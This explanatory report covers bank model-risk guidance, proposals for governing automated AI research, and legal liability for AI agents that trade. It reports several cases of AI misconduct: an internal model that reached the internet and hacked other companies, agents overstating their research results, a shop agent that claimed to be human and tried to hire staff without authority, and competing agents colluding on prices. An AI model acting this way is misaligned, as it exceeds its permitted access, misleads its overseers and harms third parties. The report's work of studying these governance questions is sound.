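Independent validation is more expensive, and banking has the most relevant experience. Trading algorithms have rules of their own, but banks also use models to estimate loan losses, detect fraud and measure risk, and US supervisors have published guidance on checking them since 2011. The current version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April. It divides validation into three parts, each of which would help with the scheduler:

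- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the design, assumptions and choice of data. A reviewer would ask why the evaluator counts only the average wait.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares a model's output with what actually happened. A list of the longest waits would reveal the neglected job.
- **Ongoing monitoring** looks for changes in conditions. It could detect that the nights were filling up.

The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed. Validation generally comes before first use, but if a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A company could similarly run its scheduler only at the workloads covered by its tests and switch to the old program for heavier ones.

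These are sensible practices, but the guidance sets no enforceable standards for US banks, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance's scope is a bigger problem for algorithms that AI systems design. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also excludes software that follows fixed rules without an underlying statistical, economic or financial theory. Suppose a bank's AI agent designs one program that estimates the risk of default and another that uses fixed rules to decide the order of outgoing payments. The guidance covers the default program, regardless of who or what wrote it. It probably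 does not cover the payment program, and it does not cover the agent.

US bank supervisors have begun to address AI agents. In April, KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reported that these agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI models, including generative and agentic ones. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. The OCC suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure and the power people have given them, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*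 (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. It lists what a bank "may" document, such as a system's purpose and the actions it can take.

Britain and Canada define models more broadly. As first issued, the Bank of England's *SS1/23* (2023) applied to every type of model that informs business decisions, whatever its technology, including models from outside suppliers. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes policy statement PS6/23* (2023) lists independent validation among the statement's five principles. The Bank's supervisory arm, the PRA, has since updated SS1/23. *Guideline E-23*, from the Canadian supervisor OSFI, will apply to banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) explains that the guideline defines a model as any method that processes input data to generate results, and expressly includes AI and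 machine learning. The payment program would probably qualify. OSFI also expects institutions to set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed, and to validate models from outside suppliers in proportion to their risk.

The Canadian definition suits AI-designed algorithms better than the American one because it does not depend on who wrote a program or what theory the program is based on. Taken literally, it would also cover many trivial spreadsheets, so it needs a way to match the effort to the stakes. The US guidance does this by ranking models by their purpose and by how much business depends on them. Under a rule that combined the two, a small firm's van-loading program might need only a short record and a test on fresh data, while a program that helps run an electricity grid would need outside experts and strict limits on its use.

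## What rules are proposed for AI systems that build other AI systems?

In automated AI research, AI systems design, train and test other AI systems. People will have to govern each new system, which may then do the next round of research, and mistakes can carry over from one system to the next. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that engineers may be unable to detect a flaw once it has passed into a trained model, and that removing it means retraining the model.

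Laboratories use new models for their own research before releasing them to customers, so rules that take effect when a product goes on the market don't cover this stage. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act go a little further by requiring frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, to publish safety frameworks that also cover models in internal use. But according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

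### Bounded and open-ended improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. AlphaEvolve did this when it searched for faster code for training Gemini, because people had decided how to measure speed. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, so nothing outside it stays fixed. If AlphaEvolve could rewrite its own evaluator and optimize for the new one, the results might drift away from anything people wanted.

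The survey also sorts systems by who validates each improvement. A person may review every change, audit the outcomes of an automatic check and decide what to deploy, or play no part. Nearly all the papers describe bounded refinement, with a person auditing outcomes. One reason is that closed loops have often worked badly. Chen and colleagues cite research in which language models largely failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. Most newer systems therefore rely on an external check, such as running the code.

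The survey can't show how common closed loops are inside the leading laboratories, because outsiders see only what those laboratories publish. Most of the proposed rules concern these same companies.

### How far automation has gone

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, but that share doesn't directly measure how much faster the work went. Suppose the tasks that Claude led used to take 26% of the researchers' time and now take none, while everything else goes at its old pace. Research would then be 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller because people still supervise the tasks that Claude leads and experiments still wait for computing power.

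METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure how much AI development is accelerating at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have been getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they used to, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

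The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that applying it means comparing current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and judging whether AI is a plausible cause of the difference. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, believes that it already has. In August, Anthropic had said in a public report that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that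 catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. A few weeks later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true, since the speed-up may have come after the October data, or AI may be maintaining a rate of progress that would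 otherwise have slowed.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of whether AI agents can invent something new by themselves. The agents had to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. That technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models that already knew of the technique did better but did not fully solve the task. The test covers a single technique, so a different choice might have produced different scores.

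These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a laboratory can speed up a great deal by having agents write code and run experiments, even if the agents rarely have a good new idea. Agents may also be getting better at choosing what to try. In an internal Anthropic experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a person's at difficult points in real projects, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The evidence suggests that agents have automated a substantial part of the labour of research, but not yet the whole process. It also suggests that a rule that takes effect when research is "twice as fast" would depend on a number that experts with privileged access can't determine.

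### A red line and two thresholds

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from several countries agreed on a red line that would forbid AI systems to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The line is strict because it requires assistance as well as approval, and someone who only accepts finished work arguably gives no assistance. But it has an obvious gap, since a model that trains its successor is improving a different system.

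In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) broaden the red line to cover improvements to other AI systems, so it applies even to ordinary work such as an agent fixing a bug in training code. They acknowledge that nobody has settled the criteria for meaningful approval. Depending on those criteria, the red line could stop much of what laboratories do today or permit all of it. A more precise line may not help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some doubted that anyone could draw an effective line, and one argued that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about.

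Clymer and colleagues drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government to propose two thresholds. For each threshold, they make two recommendations for what developers should have in place by the time they reach it.

| | Threshold One | Threshold Two |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Doing without AI agents would cost a laboratory more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers | AI agents can rapidly improve AI systems to catastrophic capabilities, with little computing power and little human help |
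| What developers should do by then | Thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train, test and assure their systems | Quickly disclose potentially catastrophic risks to their home governments |
| | Have robust tools to detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power | Prevent people and AI systems from stealing critical AI software |

Under Threshold Two, "rapidly" means within about a year, and "little computing power" means less than 100 times what leading developers use to train a model. The human help needed would be a handful of people with generic technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

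Neither threshold is easy to observe. No laboratory will lay off half its researchers to find out how much it depends on its agents. Anthropic may well have passed Threshold One, but the share of code that Claude writes doesn't prove it, because engineers could write some of that code themselves. Testing for Threshold Two by experiment would be reckless, and the paper proposes no metric for it. Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds work better as deadlines, because most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

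The recommendation on computing power is probably the easiest to check, since a company can compare the jobs running on its machines with the jobs that people authorised. Disclosure to governments would fill a gap, because when the paper appeared, the British and American AI institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track internal ones. The recommendation to understand safety-critical details is harder to enforce. Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand the evidence themselves and not rely on AI systems to assess it without a compelling reason to trust those systems, but they don't explain how an outsider could check this.

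### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to answer that question. Expert auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to the way a laboratory trains its models, and study its code and history without alerting the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice, which lasts perhaps 90 minutes and resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. The team being audited may use AI tools to find and display its work, but not to produce answers.

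At least one person on the team has to be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The team needs to understand deeply the design, the software's behaviour and the reasons for the main decisions, and to know the results well. No one has to explain why the model itself behaves as it does, because the field can't yet do that.

A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team has learned what it was missing. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to roll back the affected releases. Individuals face no disciplinary action, since people who fear punishment would have more reason to hide what they don't know.

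Auditors could examine only a sample. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail and the auditors pick *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate is 5%, that chance falls to 58%, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. Finding a single failure in 17 audits also does little to distinguish a true rate of 2% from one of 20%. A small audit programme can therefore reveal that a laboratory has largely lost track of its own research, but it will often miss an isolated failure in a critical component unless the auditors know where to look.

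The case for audits rests partly on signs that people are reading less of what AI systems write. Bodkin and colleagues analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers were making 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had made on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no detectable use of AI. This decline is suggestive, but the median regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code, and longer changes may contain more routine lines that need no comment. The leading laboratories may also differ from open-source projects, but Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

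No laboratory has tried the audits, and the grading standards are untested. Few people are both qualified to conduct them and independent of the companies, and an auditor who relies on a laboratory's goodwill for access has a reason to be lenient. The audits would also deliberately limit research to the speed at which people can understand it. This gives every competitor a reason to avoid them, so the law would probably have to require them. Even then, an unsafe change could pass, because the audits test only whether people understand the change.

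### The employees' letter and the 23 recommendations

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories claim that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow it down is a good response.

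Fist and colleagues, at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, found some empirical support for the first of these claims. They consider the other two plausible but more dependent on qualitative arguments, and note that the letter offers no specific justification for any of the three. The letter isn't a policy, but it is a significant warning because the signatories' jobs give them unusual knowledge of the subject.

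The think tank's version of pacing is conditional. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, protection for society or wider use of existing AI. People who disagree about whether research will accelerate dramatically could agree on such a rule in advance, because it would impose little burden if the acceleration never came. But Fist and colleagues leave the thresholds to later analysis, which would probably be contentious given the uncertainty about Anthropic's pace.

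The 23 recommendations from Fist and colleagues are mostly preparation for such a decision. Two concern transparency. Companies would voluntarily publish more about how they automate research, and Congress would require them to disclose how they manage the risks. One pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use and notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Three more recommendations would strengthen the government's expertise. Its main body for evaluating AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would receive at least $84 million a year and place staff inside the companies. Another six would develop technology to verify what AI developers do with their chips, which any agreement between rivals would need.

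The largest group of recommendations, seven in all, would extend the US lead in AI through tighter export controls, better protection of models from theft and more electricity and data centres. A country with a bigger lead has more room to slow down. But the data centres would also supply computing power for automated research, so these recommendations could hasten the problem that the rest of the plan is meant to prepare for. The reporting requirements are easier to defend because they would be useful even if AI progress stayed at its current pace.

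### Slowing down by choice

Some companies have begun to propose limits. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capability. On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, independent evaluators working inside companies and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He rejected a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

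Anthropic also announced two steps that don't depend on a new law. First, it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei explains that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He adds that no incident prompted the delay. Second, as an experiment, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*, citing Reuters).

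A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. In a 14-day wait, the laboratory does work that would have taken about 11.7 days with the new model, so it loses just over two days. In a 90-day wait, it would lose 15 days. The main benefit is the chance to test a model before it starts to influence its successors, and two weeks is not long for that. The rule also exempts safety research, and the company itself decides what counts as research on capabilities.

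Critics have mostly objected that these steps are too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated from a model that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Writing for the group, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks instead whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. That objection would apply even to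 a much longer wait, because Anthropic can end a voluntary experiment whenever it chooses.

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is:

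exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better. Perplexity is useful because laboratories can calculate it with little computation and compare models on the same text.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Such training can make a model much better at running experiments without improving its predictions of ordinary text. These objections are serious if perplexity is the only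 measure, but weaker if it is one of several. Anthropic would itself be subject to whichever measure the laboratories chose.

### More than a signature

The Beijing red line depends on human approval, but that approval can be a formality. For example, an agent might propose a new filter for the next model's training data and report that the filter raises test scores by 2% and that all checks have passed. An engineer with 40 similar proposals to review reads the summary and clicks "approve". Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" includes human approval of the results, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the person to understand them. They regard approval without understanding as meaningless.

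For the engineer's approval to mean more, the engineer would have to be able to explain, without the agent's help, what kinds of text the filter removes and what the test scores leave out. The decision would have to come before training starts, when a refusal wastes an afternoon's work instead of an entire training run. A refusal would also have to stop the change without harming the engineer's career. Someone who doesn't answer to the team's managers would need to check a sample of approvals, since a company racing its competitors has a strong incentive to lower its standards.

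No laboratory could do this for every line of code that its agents write. The distinction between bounded and open-ended improvement suggests concentrating the effort on changes to evaluators, training goals, safety tests and the software that monitors agents. An agent could search overnight for faster training code against a fixed evaluator, and a person could check the result in the morning for the kind of loophole that AlphaEvolve exploited. If the agent proposed a change to the evaluator itself, the work would wait until someone understood and approved the change. This would also give "assistance" in the Beijing red line a practical meaning, because people would still decide what counts as a better system.

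## Who is legally responsible when an AI system takes business decisions?

From its first day, an AI agent that buys and sells can give a supplier or customer rights with each order it sends, and a court may have to enforce them. How often this causes trouble depends partly on how well agents can run a business, which several trials have tested since 2025.

### Trials of AI-run businesses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run such a business.

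A second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, used newer models and better tools, such as an inventory system that always showed what the shop had paid for each item. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent still couldn't pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. One of the most effective changes was an instruction to look up prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared its weaknesses, so the chief executive was a poor supervisor.

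Employees also exposed legal problems. One asked for a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, with the two sides settling any difference from the market price. Both agents were ready to agree until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shop's agent, which nobody had authorised to hire staff, also began negotiating to employ a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

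Some trials removed the human check on agents' decisions. By August 2025, agents were making all the business decisions for seven real vending machines, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), although people could restock the machines for a fee. Anthropic had agents trade employees' belongings without checking back with the owners before closing a deal. It ran this market four times, and the employees exchanged the goods traded in one of the runs.

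Simulations allow longer tests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes one in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent faces daily fees, delays and hostile suppliers, and its score is the average of five runs. According to Futurism, early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with just over $8,000, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000.

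In a newer version, three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. This figure can't be compared with the solo results, because competitors affect each other's sales. The models also began to coordinate their prices, which raises competition law questions that go beyond any one company's contracts.

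The stakes in all these trials were small, and many of Anthropic's employees were trying to trick the agent. Even so, the results suggest that agents can now handle a lot of routine trade but may still agree to a contract that no competent manager would sign.

### One bad order

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an ordering agent that a software firm built around a laboratory's general-purpose model. The chain sells about 40 tonnes of onions a month. The agent misplaces a decimal point in a sales forecast and orders 400 tonnes for January, at the market price of €0.65 a kilo, from a wholesaler that the chain has never used. It sends a separate €6,500 order for each ten-tonne lorry. A human buyer has to approve only orders above €10,000, so nobody at the chain sees them.

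The bill is €260,000. The chain can sell 40 tonnes in its shops, but it can sell the other 360 tonnes only as animal feed, at €0.15 a kilo. Those 360 tonnes cost €234,000 and bring in €54,000, so the chain loses €180,000. It wants to know whether it has to accept the onions, whether its directors should have let software place the orders, and whether anyone else has to pay.

### Is the company bound?

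Rules of "attribution" determine who is legally treated as having done what a machine did. The main international text on attribution is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, adopted in July 2024 and has published with a detailed guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it.

Under the Model Law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing what their systems do, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action, and the supermarket chain did all three. An unexpected outcome alone doesn't prevent attribution to the chain, and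 the chain need not have known about the individual orders.

This is not a radical change, because an Ohio statute on electronic transactions, which Trellis reproduces, already allows two companies' electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. UNCITRAL also separates attribution from liability. Attribution connects the order to the chain, and ordinary contract law then determines what the chain owes.

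For countries that want one, the Model Law includes an optional rule on unexpected actions, Article 8. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if two conditions hold:

- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The 400 tonnes would probably fail the second condition, because a new wholesaler has no idea how many onions the chain sells. The first condition is also debatable. Companies that use language models know that these models sometimes make arithmetical mistakes, and the better known a weakness is, the harder it is to call its results unexpected. A price of €6.50 a kilo would probably meet the second condition, because any wholesaler would recognise it as ten times the market rate.

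It is less clear what a wholesaler "knew" if it also used software and all its employees were asleep. UNCITRAL considered a general rule for establishing a party's state of mind in automated dealings, but left the matter to judges. The best-known judgment on this question is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied most of the orders that kept trading going, using a program that followed prices elsewhere. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords without updating that program, which lost access to outside prices, and the supply of orders on the exchange dwindled. B2C2, a trading company, had designed its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether whenever the exchange showed too few orders. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to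 repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's. Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about. Four of the five judges disagreed. Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades when the software made them, so these judges examined what the programmer knew from writing the software until the trades. They asked whether he knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. They accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and protect his company. They also held that the customers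 had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, thought it artificial to require a programmer to foresee the exact kind of disaster that occurred. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. The programmer had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, because the error was obvious and reversing it would have harmed nobody else.

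The approaches lead to similar results for the 400 tonnes, but they could lead to different results if the wholesaler's pricing program had malfunctioned and the chain's agent had accepted its offer.

| Approach | 400 tonnes at the market price | 40 tonnes at ten times the market price |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in *Quoine* | The chain must pay | The chain must pay, unless the programmer or operator knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept, and meant to exploit this |
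| Mance's dissent | The chain must pay | The chain could cancel if the wholesaler can take the onions back without loss |
| Article 8 of the Model Law | The chain must pay | The wholesaler probably can't enforce the contract |

The majority's reasoning concerns deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. B2C2's programmer had typed in the number 10, so the judges could ask why he chose it. Nobody typed 400 tonnes into the ordering agent, and the engineers who trained its model probably never considered onion orders. Mance's test and Article 8 are easier to apply to such an agent because they depend on what a reasonable trader would have noticed. But they give traders less certainty, which matters in markets where goods are resold within seconds.

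Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on terms in advance. Quoine had said on its website that it might cancel trades at "aberrant" prices, but the court held that it hadn't given users enough notice to make this part of their contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for automated deals between businesses, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. A clause that allowed either side to cancel an unusually large order within 24 hours would have saved the chain most of its €180,000.

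### May the directors hand over the decision?

A contract made by an AI system can be valid even if the directors should not have let the system make it. Whether they breached their duties is a matter between them and the company.

Directors already delegate most decisions. British company law requires them to use independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence. In 1999, after a single trader had brought down Barings Bank, an English court held that directors who delegate a task must still supervise how it is done. Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, rarely second-guess an informed business decision that directors make in good faith. But directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's main risks, or if they ignore its warnings.

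A court would be unlikely to hold the chain's directors liable for a single loss of €180,000. The chain's controls had an obvious gap, though, because they limited the size of each order but not the total for a night. The directors would be in a much weaker position if a manager reported this gap to the board, the board did nothing, and the agent then bought 4,000 tonnes of potatoes. Telling the court that a second agent was supervising the first might not help them much, given how poorly Anthropic's artificial chief executive performed.

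An AI system can't replace a company's entire board. Delaware requires every director to be human, and German law requires the same of every member of a stock corporation's management board. Britain requires at least one human director. These rules don't prevent a human director from following a program's advice every time, but a director who never thinks about the advice may breach the duty to exercise independent judgment.

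Other types of company have looser rules. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has described how a limited liability company (LLC) could give software control of a business. The founder sets up the LLC as its only member and writes an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a program decides. The founder then withdraws as a member. The company can still own property and sign contracts, but no human controls it. Critics doubt that courts would tolerate a company without members for long.

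In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and terrorism, because the threat of prison doesn't deter software and a company would give it an identity to hide behind. He also considered such companies nearly impossible to regulate, because companies can easily move their registration, governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and jurisdictions compete for registrations by keeping their rules light. If he is right, a ban in one country would achieve little.

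In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller expected AI mainly to assist managers at first, and thought that subsidiaries with a narrow function could plausibly be among the first companies to run without people. Much of company law is designed to keep human managers loyal and careful, which would matter less in a company without any. It would matter much more which goals the software was given, because a program that maximises profit might treat a fine as an ordinary cost. They therefore expected company law to become more like public regulation.

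Both papers predate agents that could run even a vending machine, and the trials partly support each side. The agents needed people to restock shelves and rescue them from bad deals, so a lawful retailer could hardly operate without staff. But a fraud run entirely online has no shelves to restock and can continue despite many failures. LoPucki's concern is therefore more persuasive for crime than for ordinary commerce. Requiring a human director would do little to address it, because criminals already pay people to lend their names to companies.

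### Who pays for the loss?

The wholesaler can claim its money from the chain, and the chain will look for someone else to pay. UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves claims against a system's suppliers to other law. The chain's contract with the software firm may cap damages, as software contracts often do. If the cap is a year's fees of €30,000, the chain would still bear €150,000. The chain has no contract with the laboratory, and in many legal systems it is hard to sue for negligence without a contract when the only harm is financial.

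California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the legislature added through the bill AB 316, prevents any of the three companies from arguing that the agent acted on its own. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which describes the ban as narrow.

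The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no defendant who had won by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Its main example was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but a tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. Supporters of the bill, which bars this defence, didn't want to wait decades for courts to settle the point. Business groups feared that the bill could stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even evidence about what caused the harm or who else was at fault. The final text expressly allows such evidence.

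AB 316 is therefore narrower than a summary of it might suggest. It creates no new duty of care, and the injured person still has to prove the case. A developer can't defend itself by arguing that the agent caused the harm on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the agent would do. When an agent's behaviour is hard to predict, these two arguments can be quite similar.

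The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage that defective products cause, whether or not they were careless. It treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It also covers companies that develop a product for their own use, so a chain that built its own agent could count as a manufacturer.

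The chain can't claim for its onions under the directive. Only human beings can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. According to the explanatory recitals, purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves.

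Suppose, however, that the agent also waived the food safety certificate the chain normally demands, and a customer became ill from contaminated onions. The customer could claim against the onion producer, because food is a product too. A claim against the software firm would be more unusual. The customer would have to show that the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and that this caused the illness.

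The directive makes that easier to prove. Once the customer presents a plausible case, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or the causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that the defect or link is likely. The firm can rebut these presumptions. It can't exclude its liability to the customer by contract.

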